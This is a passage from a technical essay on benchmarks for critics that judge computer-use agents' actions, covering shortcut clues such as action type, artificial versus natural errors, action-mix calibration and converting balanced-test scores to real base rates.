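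In general, let *w* be the share of the test's cases that have a given action type, and *q* the share of those cases that are correct. The best a judge can do from the type alone is to give the commoner answer for each type, which earns

accuracy = Σ *w* × max(*q*, 1 − *q*).

The shortcut's accuracy here is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.66. The gain over guessing is Σ *w* × |*q* − ½|, so a type of a given size adds more the further its *q* is from one half. Typing and terminating make up only a fifth of the cases but account for half of the 16-point gain.

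The remedy is to balance each type separately, with 30 correct and 30 incorrect clicks, 10 correct and 10 incorrect swipes, and 5 correct and 5 incorrect cases of each other type. Every *q* is then ½, and the judge scores 50% whatever the values of *w*. Builders can therefore still choose any mix of actions.

Balancing a finished test this way would discard 32 of the 100 cases and leave only one correct and one incorrect case each for typing and terminating. Builders could instead keep all 100, calculate balanced accuracy for each type and average the results. The type-only judge gives the same answer for every case of a type, so it would score 50%. But the TPR for typing would depend on a single case, so the average would be very noisy. There is no good substitute for collecting more correct examples of the rare types.

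If the totals are equal, two bar charts are enough to find the size of the shortcut. Let *P* be a type's share of all correct actions and *N* its share of all incorrect ones. Then the formula becomes

accuracy = ½ + ¼ × Σ |*P* − *N*|.

The same calculation works for any clue a judge could use. *CUARewardBench* reports how many good and bad actions it has in each of ten software categories. A judge that used only the category, and always gave the more common answer for it, would be right on 187 of 346 actions, or 54.0%. Always answering yes gets 52.6%, so using the category barely helps.

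The formula overstates how well the shortcut works when groups are small, because it uses the same labels to pick each group's best answer and to score it. If coin tosses decided the labels in groups of four, the formula would still give about 69% on average. It's safer to fit the rule on one part of the test and score it on another.

### Could this happen in OS-Critic Bench?

In their supplement, Wu and colleagues give the mix of actions on each platform in OS-Critic Bench and state a 1:1 ratio of correct to incorrect cases for the whole test. They do not break down the labels by action type there, and neither the action mix nor the 1:1 ratio implies an equal split within each type.

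The splits may be unequal because every proposed action in the test comes from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which is much better at some actions than others. On AgentNetBench, the source of the desktop cases, *OpenCUA* reports that this model succeeded on 50.7% of actions with a screen position, such as clicks, 40.8% of typing and keyboard actions, and 3.1% of termination actions.

These figures seem to group the steps by the recorded action, not by the model's proposed action. If so, the 3.1% means that the model almost never stopped when it should have. The relevant figure for a judge is how often the model is wrong when it proposes stopping.

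Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bel*, provide some evidence on this for another agent, GUI-R1-3B. Their method samples several actions for each step and lets a judge replace the agent's first choice. They examined the steps where the judge replaced a wrong action with a right one. On GUI-Odyssey, which also supplies phone cases for OS-Critic Bench, the most common mistake in these steps was stopping too early. A critic that rejects every "terminate" might well gain a few points on similar data. The evidence is only suggestive, because it covers only errors where a better action was available and the judge found it, not a random sample of errors.

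### Clues from how the errors were made

If the correct actions come from recordings of people and the incorrect ones from a computer program, a critic can learn to recognize which actions the program produced. Wu and colleagues used four kinds of rule to create the errors in their training data. The last column below lists clues that these rules could leave. These clues are inferred from the rules, and the paper does not test for them.

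| Error type | How the program makes it | Possible clue without the screenshot |
|---|---|---|
| Operation failure | types before the click that activates the text field, repeats a click, or adds a useless scroll | no click before the typing, or the same click twice in a row |
| Poor recovery from an error | inserts the next screen from a similar-looking trajectory and treats every action except "back" as wrong | whether the action is "back" |
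| Mistimed termination | stops an unfinished task, or adds actions after a finished one | a "terminate" after very few steps |
| Wrong element | keeps the type of action but moves it to another element | very little |

The last of the four recipes is the best protected against shortcuts, because its correct and incorrect versions have the same action type. The program uses a detector to find the other elements on the screen and picks at most one from each quarter, so the wrong clicks also vary in position.

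The errors in OS-Critic Bench come from a real agent, so a critic that has only learned to spot errors made by rule should gain little there. Wu and colleagues trained one model on errors labeled by GPT-4o and another on the same number of errors made by rule. The table compares the two models on this test, with true positive and true negative rates calculated from accuracy and F1 as before.

| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Accuracy | TPR | TNR |
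|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 81.8% | 34.7% |
| Errors labeled by GPT-4o | 55.4% | 91.9% | 19.0% |
| Errors made by rule | 60.0% | 90.5% | 29.5% |

The rule-made errors gave the higher accuracy, and the paper concludes that they are better training material than GPT-4o's noisy labels. That seems fair, but the model caught fewer real errors after training on 50,000 artificial ones: 109 of 369, compared with 128 before any training, so its whole gain in accuracy came from approving more correct actions.

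A model that had learned the signs of the four recipes and approved everything without them could produce this result. So could a general drift towards leniency, and the experiment can't tell the two apart. Artificial errors can still be useful in training. OS-Oracle-7B, trained on the full set of about 310,000 examples, reached a TNR of 50.4%, but only after reinforcement learning.

The comparison also doesn't settle whether artificial errors are better than natural ones, since the natural ones had unreliable labels.

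### Agents' own mistakes

Wang and colleagues avoided artificial errors when they trained GAIA. They took both the correct and the incorrect actions from two versions of the agent UI-TARS, so a critic cannot separate them by detecting whether a person or a machine made the click.

They also kept a nearly even split, with about 134,000 correct and 137,000 incorrect actions in the first round of training. As in the invented test, these totals don't show the split within each type of action. In a sample of 300 incorrect actions, 64% were clicks, 13% opened an app, 9% were swipes and 4% were typing. The main text doesn't give the same breakdown for correct actions, which the formula also needs.

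The missing breakdown of correct actions by type could matter. If opening an app made up 5% of the correct actions, its shares of correct and incorrect actions would differ by 8 points. The shares of the other types would then have to differ by at least 8 points in total in the opposite direction, so a judge that used only the action type could score at least 54%.

GAIA has learned more than action types, though. In ScreenSpotV2, the task is always to click the element that the instruction describes, so the action type can't distinguish correct proposals from incorrect ones. Choosing among eight proposals, the critic raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on this test from 65.0% to 70.4%. With the stronger UI-TARS 1.5, accuracy fell from 90.8% to 90.2%.

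Wang and colleagues believe that critics are better when trained on natural errors. On AndroidControl, their critic raised Qwen2.5-VL's success per step by 2.8 points, against 0.3 for UI-Genie-RM, whose training errors came partly from recipes such as cutting a task short. The two critics differ in other ways too, so this is fairly weak evidence that natural errors explain the gap.

Natural errors can still contain clues to the correct label if the labels come from a recording, as GAIA's do. In one of the paper's examples, clicking the Back icon on the screen and pressing the phone's own Back button do the same thing, but only one matches the recording. The first version of the critic did not choose the matching action, but the second, trained on more data, did. The paper presents this as an improvement but concedes that the rejected action was not really wrong. On this step, the critic had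 apparently learned a pattern in the dataset rather than anything about the task.

### Mismatched screens and stated intentions

A critic that judges an action after it runs can pick up different clues, because it sees two screens. *VisCritic* takes its correct cases from successful attempts and creates incorrect ones in four ways:

- It replaces the action with another from the same attempt and keeps both screens.
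- It replaces the second screen with one from a different attempt.
- It uses pairs of screens that are almost identical, as examples of actions that had no effect.
- It takes steps from failed attempts, after the estimated point where things went wrong.

The first method is the safest because the same two screens can appear with the right action or a wrong one, so a critic cannot judge the case from the screens alone. The second is riskier because a critic might notice that the screens show two different apps and reject the case without considering the action. The third could teach a critic that a small change means failure, although many correct actions change only a digit or a checkbox.

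In one of the paper's experiments, the researchers replaced the critic's learned comparison of the two screens with raw pixel differences. F1 fell only from 84.2% to 78.4% on actions that had no effect, but from 85.6% to 63.8% on changes of meaning, such as a new page. A test with many ineffective actions would therefore overstate the ability of a critic that does little more than compare pixels.

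The training set has about 1.6 incorrect cases for every correct one, so a critic that always answered "incorrect" would be right on about 62% of them. Balancing the totals would remove that advantage, but it would not fix the mismatched screens.

A critic can also rely on the agent's own description of its next action. Lee and colleagues note that a critic may approve a sensible description, such as double-clicking the folder "SpecialProjects", when the coordinates point somewhere else. They hid the description in 30% of their critic's training examples and drew a red X on the screenshot where the click would land.

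### The outcome of the attempt

A critic that sees a whole attempt may judge every action by whether the attempt succeeded. Suppose that 80% of a test's correct actions come from successful attempts and 80% of its incorrect actions come from failed ones. A critic that approved every action in the successful attempts and rejected every action in the failed ones would score 80% without evaluating any individual action. Using equal numbers of correct and incorrect actions wouldn't prevent this, nor would using equal numbers of successful and failed attempts.

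*CUARewardBench* counters this shortcut by labeling bad actions in successful attempts and good actions in failed ones. The shortcut disappears completely only if the share of actions that come from successful attempts is the same for good actions as for bad ones. The benchmark's annotation table counts actions by software category, not by the outcome of the attempt, so it doesn't show how close the two shares are.

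Comparing judges' accuracy on the benchmark's two prompts could help to check whether an attempt's outcome reveals which steps are correct. If it does, judges should be more accurate with the prompt that shows the whole attempt than with the one that stops at the step in question. Even equal accuracy would not be conclusive, because the prompts also differ in wording, and a model that had never trained on these labels might not use the outcome as a clue.

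The training data for *VisCritic* has the opposite design, because all of its correct cases come from successful attempts.

### Hiding part of the input

Builders cannot list every possible clue in advance, so a more general check is to hide information a judge should need and see how well the judge does without it.

Researchers in neighboring fields found shortcuts in their tests some years ago. In 2017, a popular test of questions about images was revised because models could often answer from the question alone. The new version paired each question with two similar images that required different answers, so a model that ignored the picture could get at most one of the two right. In 2018, several groups studied tests of language inference, in which a model must say whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another. Models trained on the hypothesis alone did far better than chance.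 People who wrote the test sentences had favored certain words, such as negations, for certain answers.

*The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) found the same problem in multimodal reward models, which score answers to questions about images. Removing the images during training or testing lowered accuracy only slightly on data like the training data, but the text-only shortcuts failed on new kinds of data. A test drawn from the same source as a critic's training data could therefore fail to reveal the shortcut.

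For action critics, the equivalent of the 2017 remedy would be to give every screen and instruction one correct and one incorrect action of the same type. A judge that ignored the action or looked only at its type would then score 50%.

OS-Critic Bench has one proposed action per screenshot, so the screenshot is another possible clue to whether the action is correct. A judge that could identify which screens are difficult for Qwen2.5-VL-7B could reject more actions on those screens without considering the actions.

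Pairs of right and wrong actions do not have to be artificial, because an agent that answers the same step several times often produces both. In Fan and colleagues' development data, the sampled actions differed in outcome on 1,372 steps.

### What a partial-input score means

A judge that can't see the screenshot may still score above 50% without using a shortcut, because it can reject a misspelled file name, or a third identical click in a row, from the text alone. Likewise, a judge that can't see the instruction can reject a click on an empty part of the screen. But a judge that sees only the action type has no good grounds for any verdict, so a score well above 50% is a clear sign of a shortcut.

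A judge that is only prompted, without training on similar labels, hasn't learned the test's quirks, so a poor score without the screenshot does not show that the test is free of clues. For this reason, the language researchers trained their models on half of the input.

In *RiOSWorld* (2025), a test of risky behavior by agents, the judge gave mostly similar verdicts with and without screenshots, except on tasks with office software and accounts. This result is hard to interpret. The text may contain enough evidence of what the agent meant to do, in which case the similarity is harmless, or the judge may be trusting the agent's description of its actions.

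Fan and colleagues came closest to auditing an action-critic test. They ran Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each possible answer, on part of GUI-Critic-Test, which Wanyan and colleagues built. Jev was more accurate than GUI-Critic-R1, a critic trained for this task, when given the screenshot. Without the screenshot, it did worse than a rule that reads only the action type.

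Fan and colleagues correctly take this as evidence that Jev uses the screen. It also shows the weakness of audits with untrained judges. Jev had at least as much information as the simple rule and still did worse, so the remaining text may still have been informative despite Jev's low score. For the test itself, the important figure is how much the rule gains over a constant answer, which the order of the two scores doesn't establish.

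They also hid parts of the input when Jev had to choose among an agent's proposals. With the full input, Jev raised GUI-R1-3B's step success rate from 60.7% to 65.4%. It achieved only a little of this gain when given the action as text without a screenshot, and more when given the screenshot and the click's coordinates. The full gain required a red circle marking the click on the screenshot. This suggests that most of the improvement came from looking at what was under the click, not from the action's wording or type.

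In another check, they added a gray border to the screenshots and shifted the clicks to match. Jev's scores moved by only 0.06 on average, and most of the gain remained. For comparison, scores from two identical requests on another dataset differed by 0.04. A judge that relied on remembered screenshots or exact coordinates would probably have changed its verdicts more often.

### Trivial judges as a minimum check

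Yin and colleagues require every task in VerifierBench to expose three trivial verifiers:

- one that accepts everything, which an invalid solution must catch;
- one that rejects everything, which a valid solution must catch;
- one that accepts only the reference solution, which a different valid solution must catch.

All 222 tasks passed. The third check is the most useful addition for tests of action critics. If the recorded action is "Buy Now", a critic that approves only recorded actions should lose points for rejecting "Add to Cart", but a test that labels actions by whether they match the recording would give that critic a perfect score.

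Of the 1,566 valid solutions in VerifierBench, 222 are reference solutions. A verifier that accepted only those 222 would reject about 86% of the valid solutions but still have a plain accuracy of 73.1%, because it would also reject all 3,427 invalid ones. So a test needs many alternative solutions, and its score must give them enough weight.

The requirement is easy to meet. One incorrect case among 100 is enough to expose a verifier that accepts everything. The requirement also would not catch the type-only judge in the invented test, which makes 34 mistakes and still scores 66%. Builders of action-critic tests would need to add that judge to the list and report its score, rather than only whether it fails.

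Yin and colleagues also removed or altered single checks in their reference verifiers, in 1,410 different ways, and confirmed that at least one test case exposed each change. This method has no direct equivalent for action critics, because their labels usually come from people rather than from a program with separate checks. Yin and colleagues also looked for cases within a task that gave the verifier identical information but had opposite labels, and found none among 4,993. The same search would be easy to run on tests of action critics.

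No builder of an action-critic benchmark appears to have published a comparable audit. For OS-Critic Bench, Wu and colleagues report neither the score of a judge that sees only the action type nor a test without the screenshot or the instruction. The type-only score could be calculated without running a model, since every case already has an action type and a label.

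## Should the mix of actions follow real usage?

Equal numbers of correct and incorrect cases within each action type would remove the action-type shortcut, but would not determine how many clicks, swipes and typed entries a test should contain. One option is action-mix calibration, which means choosing cases so that the mix of actions resembles real usage, as Wu and colleagues did for OS-Critic Bench.

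### How calibration works

The builder sets a target share for each type of action on each platform, then multiplies it by the platform's number of cases to get the number to collect. For example, a target of 53.2% clicks among 438 phone cases means 233 clicks. The builder then draws that many cases of each type from a pool of labeled actions, ideally half correct and half incorrect, and leaves out the rest.

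These are the shares in OS-Critic Bench, with the number of cases they imply in brackets:

| Action | Phone (438) | Web (148) | Desktop (152) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click (left click on web and desktop) | 53.2% (233) | 68.9% (102) | 69.7% (106) |
| Swipe or scroll | 17.1% (75) | 7.4% (11) | none |
| Terminate | 9.6% (42) | 9.5% (14) | 9.2% (14) |
| Type | 8.0% (35) | 9.5% (14) | 9.9% (15) |
| System button | 6.4% (28) | | |
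| Wait | 2.7% (12) | 0.7% (1) | |
| Open an app | 2.5% (11) | | |
| Long press | 0.5% (2) | | |
| Press a key | | 2.0% (3) | 2.0% (3) |
| Move the mouse | | 2.0% (3) | 2.6% (4) |
| Double click | | | 2.6% (4) |
| Drag | | | 2.6% (4) |
| Right click | | | 1.3% (2) |

The web part has a single "wait" action, which is either correct or incorrect, so the 1:1 ratio can't hold within every type.

### Where the target shares come from

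Wu and colleagues say they chose their target mix of actions "to better align with everyday human–GUI behavior" (GUI stands for graphical user interface), but they name no usage data behind the targets in their supplement. The shares do look a lot like those in the datasets that supplied the screens.

For AgentNetBench, the source of the desktop cases, *OpenCUA* lists 850 clicks, 137 typed entries, 100 terminations, 45 mouse moves, 30 key combinations, 28 single key presses, 27 drags, 19 double clicks, 18 scrolls and 17 right clicks. That is about 67% clicks, 11% typing and 1.3% right clicks. Changing the type of about 6% of the desktop cases in OS-Critic Bench would make the two mixes identical. (The AgentNetBench counts need some caution, because they add up to 1,271 while the same table gives a total of 2,143 actions.)

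The sources of the phone test cases include AndroidControl and GUI-Odyssey. *Say One Thing, Do Another?* (2025) reports that 54.2% of the actions in AndroidControl are clicks and 12.8% are scrolls, and *HiconAgent* (2025) reports that 0.36% of the actions in GUI-Odyssey are long presses. These shares are close to those in OS-Critic Bench.

So the "realistic" mix may be just the mix of the source datasets. Those datasets record people, but not their everyday computer use. The annotators for *OpenCUA* chose from a list of about 200 applications and websites and had to demonstrate tasks of more than 15 steps.

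The share of "terminate" actions is artificial, because people don't perform a special action when they finish a task. Dataset builders add one to the end of each recording, so its share is roughly one divided by the number of actions per task. AndroidControl has short tasks, and 16.5% of its actions are terminations. In the longer Windows recordings of *OpenCUA*, the share is 4.4%. A target of 9% to 10% implies that a typical task takes ten or eleven actions.

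### What measured frequencies show

The closest thing to a log of everyday use is fairly old and covers only the mouse. *Intrusion Detection Using Mouse Dynamics* (2018) analyzed recordings of people doing their own daily work. About 70% of their mouse actions were clicks, 20% were moves without a click and 10% were drags. In the desktop part of OS-Critic Bench, drags are only about 3% of the mouse actions.

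Several newer sources count keyboard actions too. *VideoAgentTrek* (2025) lists 771,945 raw events from 154 hours of the recordings made for *OpenCUA*. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) recorded office work on desktop computers. *EntWorld* (2026) logged AI agents instead of people on 1,756 tasks in browser-based business software.

| Source | Clicks | Typing | Scrolls | Drags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Critic Bench, desktop | 69.7% | 9.9% | none | 2.6% |
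| *OpenCUA*, Windows | 60.0% | 7.9% | 4.5% | 4.4% |
| *OpenCUA*, Ubuntu | 63.6% | 9.8% | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| *VideoAgentTrek* | 53.1% | 10.5% | 6.5% | 4.3% |
| *Desktop-Delta Bench* | 70.8% | 8.7% | 2.1% | 11.1% |
| *EntWorld* (agents) | 74.5% | 7.9% | 1.8% | none |

Clicks dominate in every dataset, but the share of drags varies more than fourfold even among the recordings of people. *T2T Technical Report* (2026), which reconstructs 937,912 steps from video tutorials, reports a share of drags in between, at 7.8%. Some of this variation presumably comes from differences in the tasks, since arranging slides takes more dragging than filling in forms.

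The mix also depends on how software counts actions. Single key presses are 18% of the events in *VideoAgentTrek* but only 4% to 6% of the actions in *OpenCUA*, although both use the same kind of recordings, probably because *OpenCUA* merges consecutive key presses into one typed entry. A builder who wants a realistic mix has to decide whose usage to copy and what counts as one action, and OS-Critic Bench doesn't state either choice.

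### Why follow usage at all

A test that overrepresents rare actions can badly misstate everyday performance. Suppose critic A is right on 80% of clicks and swipes but only 50% of the other six phone actions, while critic B is right on 65% of each type. With the phone mix in OS-Critic Bench, A scores 71% and B scores 65%. With equal numbers of all eight types, A drops to 57.5% and ranks below B, even though A is the better critic for an agent that mostly clicks and swipes.

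Published results for agents also show that the mix of actions can change which agent scores higher. On AgentNetBench, which keeps the recorded mix, two agents from 2025, OpenCUA-32B and OpenAI's computer-use agent, got 79.1% and 73.1% of steps right. OpenAI's agent was much better at stopping at the right moment (80.0% against 55.7%) but worse at mouse and keyboard actions. If mouse actions, keyboard actions and stopping each counted for a third of the score, OpenAI's agent would lead by 69.7% to 67.9%.

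There is also evidence that realistic tasks change rankings. *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let people submit their own tasks and compare two anonymous agents on each. In a sample of 1,000 submissions, 793 were unlike anything in OSWorld, and the agents ranked differently on these than on the rest. This supports using realistic tasks, but matching the real share of clicks doesn't guarantee that the tasks are realistic. For example, nearly half of the set-ups that users chose were for Chrome, and a test could match the real mix of actions but still contain too few browser tasks.

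### What a usage-shaped test misses

The phone part has only two long presses, so a critic's accuracy on them can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A critic that misjudged both would lose less than half a percentage point of phone accuracy. The desktop part has the same problem with its two right clicks.

Rare actions matter because mistakes involving them can do harm. A long press may start selecting messages for deletion, and a drag can move a file into the wrong folder. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) includes asking the user a question among its rare actions. An agent that wrongly skips the question may do something the user didn't want.

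The type of action is only a rough guide to how much harm it can do, though. Deleting a file or confirming a payment usually takes an ordinary click. A test with many long presses could still have very few dangerous clicks, so test builders who worry about harm should also select cases by their consequences. *GUITAR* (2026) found a similar problem with screens. A few common screens dominate an agent's step-level score, so rare but critical ones hardly affect it.

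Another objection is that a critic judges agents' proposals, and agents don't act like people. *Beyond Clicking* (2026) found that models often click even when the instruction directly requires a drag. A critic for such an agent would receive few drags and many clicks that should have been drags. Matching the test to human behavior would replace some of those wrong clicks with drags that the agent seldom proposes. It would be better to match the mix of actions the agent proposes, but that mix changes with every new agent.

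A test whose actions follow real usage can still have an unrealistic mix of errors. In the data behind *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report*, frequent actions made up 80.1% of the total and had an average reward of 88.3%, while rare actions averaged 71.5%. Rare actions were a fifth of the steps but accounted for about 38% of the lost reward. If errors follow the same pattern, a test that matches the real mix of actions and has equal numbers of correct and incorrect cases for each type would include only about half as many errors on rare actions as it should. Giving the incorrect cases their own realistic mix would fix this, but critics could then use the action type as a shortcut for guessing whether a case is correct.

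Common actions can be harder than rare ones. *SEE* (2026) found that tapping was the hardest action for most of the phone agents it tested, because it required picking the right element among many similar ones. Swiping and going back were easier for strong agents.

### Training data with a flatter mix

Researchers often deliberately train agents on a mix of actions that differs from real usage. Leung, Xi and Zuo (2025), in *AndroidControl-Curated*, argue that a model trained mostly on clicks neglects typing and scrolling. They sort the training data by action type and draw each batch so that rarer types appear more often than in the original data. Their 3-billion-parameter model scored 75.3% on the harder part of their corrected version of AndroidControl, close to the 76.5% of a 235-billion-parameter model. But they don't state the target shares or test the model without this step, so the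 more even mix may have contributed little to the result.

*Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* reports that the team raised the share of rare actions in reinforcement learning from about 20% to about 40%. The reward for rare actions rose by 6.4 points and the reward for frequent ones by 4.0. These gains are consistent with a benefit from the extra examples, but the team did not do a comparison run with the original mix.

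Clicks account for around 60% of the 81,000 steps in the first training set for GUI-Libra, and long presses are rare. For reinforcement learning, Yang and colleagues cut the set to 40,000 steps by thinning out early steps and phone data, but they did not equalize the action types. They thinned out the early steps because many tasks begin on the same few screens, such as a phone's home screen. Tests have the same problem, since testing a critic on a fiftieth home-screen click adds little information after the first 49.

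None of this shows that a test should have equal numbers of each action. A model can't learn an action that hardly ever appears in its training data, but a tester can collect extra cases of rare actions and then adjust the score so that they don't count too heavily.

### Equal sampling with usage weights

The correction is simple. The tester collects the same number of cases for every type, calculates the critic's accuracy *a* on each, and weights it by that type's share of real usage, *w*:

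overall accuracy = Σ *w* × *a*

With *n* cases of a type, the standard error of this score is

√( Σ *w*² × *a*(1 − *a*)/*n* ).

Equal sampling would give each of the eight action types about 55 of the 438 phone cases. If the critic is 65% accurate on every type, the overall standard error rises from about 2.3 to 3.7 points, because clicks still carry 53.2% of the weight but have only 55 cases instead of 233. Getting back to 2.3 points would take about 1,170 cases in total.

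A much cheaper option is to guarantee a minimum for each type and divide the remaining cases according to usage. The middle row shows this with a minimum of 30:

| Phone test of 438 cases | Clicks | Long presses | Standard error, overall | Standard error, long presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows usage | 233 | 2 | 2.3 points | 34 points |
| At least 30 of each type | 192 | 30 | 2.4 points | 8.7 points |
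| Equal numbers | 55 | 55 | 3.7 points | 6.4 points |

The minimum of 30 adds almost no error to the overall result and makes the long-press result usable, though still rough. Using equal numbers of each action type is worth the extra error only if the results for each type matter about as much as the overall result.

*Say One Thing, Do Another?* included extra examples of a rare action among the 200 steps per dataset it selected for human annotation. Long presses are 0.55% of the actions in CAGUI, a set of phone tasks, so a random sample of 200 would have contained about one, but the paper's sample had six.

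*Desktop-Delta Bench*, which tests whether models can tell what action happened between two screenshots, keeps the natural mix of actions, but its main score is the average F1 over five groups of actions. Scrolls therefore count as much as clicks, although only about 33 of the 1,550 cases are scrolls. This keeps clicks from dominating the score, but a fifth of the weight goes to a very small sample, and the average no longer describes performance in everyday use.

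The main difficulty with setting a minimum is finding enough cases of rare actions. At the rate long presses occur in GUI-Odyssey, a builder would have to search about 8,300 recorded steps to find 30 of them, and about 15,000 to find 55. Half of the cases must also be errors. It may be quicker to write tasks that need a long press and let several agents attempt them.

Once the labels exist, the weights can change without new labeling. A tester can use one set for people's actions and another for a particular agent's proposals, or give more weight to types whose errors do more damage. The tester can also easily correct the mismatch between actions and errors by weighting each type's TPR by its share of the agent's correct actions and each type's TNR by its share of the agent's errors. This requires equal treatment of both classes within each type, but not a realistic number of cases.

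Public data may already be enough to set good weights for each type of agent action. Computer Agent Arena records every action that agents take on tasks from real users, and Wang and colleagues have released the data. Their paper doesn't report how often each type of action occurs, but anyone could count this from the logs.

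## Does a score on a balanced test predict results in use?

GPT-5 has a TPR of 67.5% and a TNR of 68.8% on OS-Critic Bench. If it kept those rates while checking 1,000 actions by an agent that gets 900 of them right, it would reject about 69 of the 100 incorrect actions and about 293 of the 900 correct ones. Only 19% of its rejections would be right, compared with 68% on the balanced test.

This is an instance of Bayes' rule, which is easiest to see in odds. If *p* is the base rate,

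right rejections / wrong rejections = TNR/(1 − TPR) × (1 − *p*)/*p*.

The first factor depends on the critic and is about 2.1 for GPT-5. The second depends on the agent. It is 1 on a balanced test and 1/9 for an agent that is right 90% of the time. The table applies the formula to three critics, using their rates on OS-Critic Bench.

| Base rate | GPT-5: share of rejections that are right | OS-Oracle-7B | GUI-Critic-R1 |
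|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 68% | 78% | 73% |
| 70% | 48% | 60% | 54% |
| 90% | 19% | 28% | 23% |
| 97% | 6% | 10% | 8% |

GPT-5 has the highest accuracy of the three on the balanced test, but its rejections are the least reliable at every base rate. Its approvals are more useful, since about 95% of the actions it approves are correct at a base rate of 90%.

Any other measure converts in the same way. At the new base rate *p*, the share of true positives is *p* × TPR, false negatives *p* × (1 − TPR), true negatives (1 − *p*) × TNR, and false positives (1 − *p*) × (1 − TNR). Precision, accuracy and F1 can all be calculated from these four shares. The conversion requires both TPR and TNR, so it isn't possible for a benchmark that publishes only accuracy.

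### Estimating how often an agent errs

It also needs the base rate, which nobody knows for a new agent without labeling its actions. The critic's own approvals can give an estimate. Write FPR for 1 − TNR, the share of incorrect actions that the critic approves. If the critic approves a share *y* of all actions, the equation that Jain and colleagues used to correct judges' estimates gives

*p* = (*y* − FPR)/(TPR − FPR).

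If GPT-5 approves 64% of an agent's actions, the estimated share of correct actions is (0.64 − 0.312)/(0.675 − 0.312), or about 90%. Someone who treated the approval rate as the share of correct actions would think that the agent errs on 36% of its steps.

The formula comes from work on medical screening in the 1970s. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language-model judges and add a margin of error. When the critic has judged a very large number of actions, the standard error is approximately

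√( *p*² × TPR × (1 − TPR)/*P* + (1 − *p*)² × TNR × (1 − TNR)/*N* ) / (TPR − FPR),

where *P* and *N* are the numbers of correct and incorrect actions in the labeled test. With 369 of each, GPT-5's estimate of 90% has a standard error of 6 points. The true base rate could be anywhere from about 78% to 100%, so the agent might err on a fifth of its steps or on almost none.

Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the TPR, because *p*² is 0.81 and (1 − *p*)² is 0.01. A test of the same size with 664 correct and 74 incorrect actions would reduce the standard error to 4.7 points, so equal numbers are not the best choice for estimating a high base rate. The paper recommends labeling a few cases of each kind first, then more of the kind that contributes most to the error.

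A balanced test does not bias the estimate, though, because the formula uses only the two rates. It does bias some other corrections. One assumes that an approval or a rejection is as likely to be right in use as it was on the test, and would put this agent's base rate at 55%. Another adds the critic's average error on the test to the approval rate, and would give 65%. In the paper's simulations, only the formula above stayed unbiased when the share of correct cases differed between the labeled set and real use.

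The estimate is useless if the critic barely distinguishes correct actions from incorrect ones. ScaleCUA-32B's TPR and FPR are only about 2 points apart, so a 1-point change in its approval rate moves the estimate by about 50 points.

### When the rates themselves change

Both the conversion and the estimate depend on the critic's TPR and TNR staying the same in use, which is doubtful for OS-Critic Bench because its errors all come from one small model. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and then had each model judge the solutions of all 15. The judges' TNR fell as the model that wrote the solutions got better. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by the small model Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. The TPR stayed high and rose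 slightly.

The researchers attribute this to the kind of mistake each model makes. Weak models contradict themselves, which a judge easily notices. A strong model that misses a case early on tends to reason consistently from there, so its wrong answer looks sound. An agent that misreads the instruction and then fills in the wrong form perfectly would pose the same problem, although the experiment did not include clicks or screens.

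A change in TNR can have a large effect on the estimate. Suppose that a critic has a TPR of 95% and a TNR of 68% on a test built from a weak agent's errors, and that its TNR falls to 17% on a stronger agent that gets 80% of its steps right. The critic approves 92.6% of that agent's actions. With the test's TPR and TNR, the formula gives a base rate of 96%, which implies an error rate of about 4% instead of the true 20%.

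Harder tasks can lower the TPR instead. Zhou and colleagues found that judges often solve the problem themselves for comparison, and on hard problems they get it wrong and reject a correct answer. The safest remedy for either change is to label a few hundred of the agent's steps and measure both rates again.

### Live tests of three critics

A critic's effect on an agent also depends on what the agent does after a rejection, which a set of labeled actions cannot measure. Wu and colleagues therefore also ran OS-Oracle-7B and two other critics alongside agents on live tasks, letting the agents make up to three new proposals after a rejection. The table gives the share of tasks the agents completed.

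| Agent and tasks | No critic | OS-Oracle-7B | GPT-4o | GUI-Critic-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, OSWorld | 29.2% | 31.0% | 28.5% | 24.2% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, AndroidWorld | 31.6% | 33.6% | 30.2% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, OSWorld | 5.0% | 11.6% | 4.7% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, AndroidWorld | 22.4% | 31.9% | 24.0% | 29.4% |

OS-Oracle-7B, the most accurate of the three critics on OS-Critic Bench, was also the best in all four live tests, which is some support for the benchmark. GPT-4o came second on the benchmark but beat GUI-Critic-R1 in only one of those tests. Converting the scores to a base rate of 90% does not improve the prediction, because it would put GUI-Critic-R1 ahead of OS-Oracle-7B.

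The size of a difference in test scores doesn't predict the size of the difference in use either. On the desktop cases of OS-Critic Bench, OS-Oracle-7B was right on 100 of 152 and GPT-4o on 97. But on live desktop tasks, OS-Oracle-7B more than doubled Qwen2.5-VL-72B's success rate, while GPT-4o slightly lowered it. GUI-Critic-R1, which was trained only on phone data, was about 59% accurate on both phone and desktop cases but did worse on desktops in the live tests.

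Some of the differences in live success rates are too small to interpret. In *CANDID*, Lee and Choi (2026) ran each of their main OSWorld experiments five times, and the success rates had standard deviations of 0.7 to 2.2 points between runs. UI-TARS's gain of 1.8 points with OS-Oracle-7B could easily be chance, and its gain on AndroidWorld amounts to two or three tasks. The larger changes, such as the 5-point loss with GUI-Critic-R1 on OSWorld and Qwen2.5-VL-72B's gains of 6.6 and 9.5 points with OS-Oracle-7B, are less likely to be chance.

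Wu and colleagues argue that UI-TARS gains little because it is poor at following instructions outside its training and so can't make much use of a critic's feedback, while the general-purpose Qwen2.5-VL-72B can. Another possibility is that Qwen2.5-VL-72B gains more because it fails more often and leaves more to correct. That could matter on OSWorld, where it fails 95% of the tasks. On AndroidWorld the two agents' failure rates are closer (78% and 68%), but their gains still differ by more than 7 points, so the researchers' explanation seems better there.

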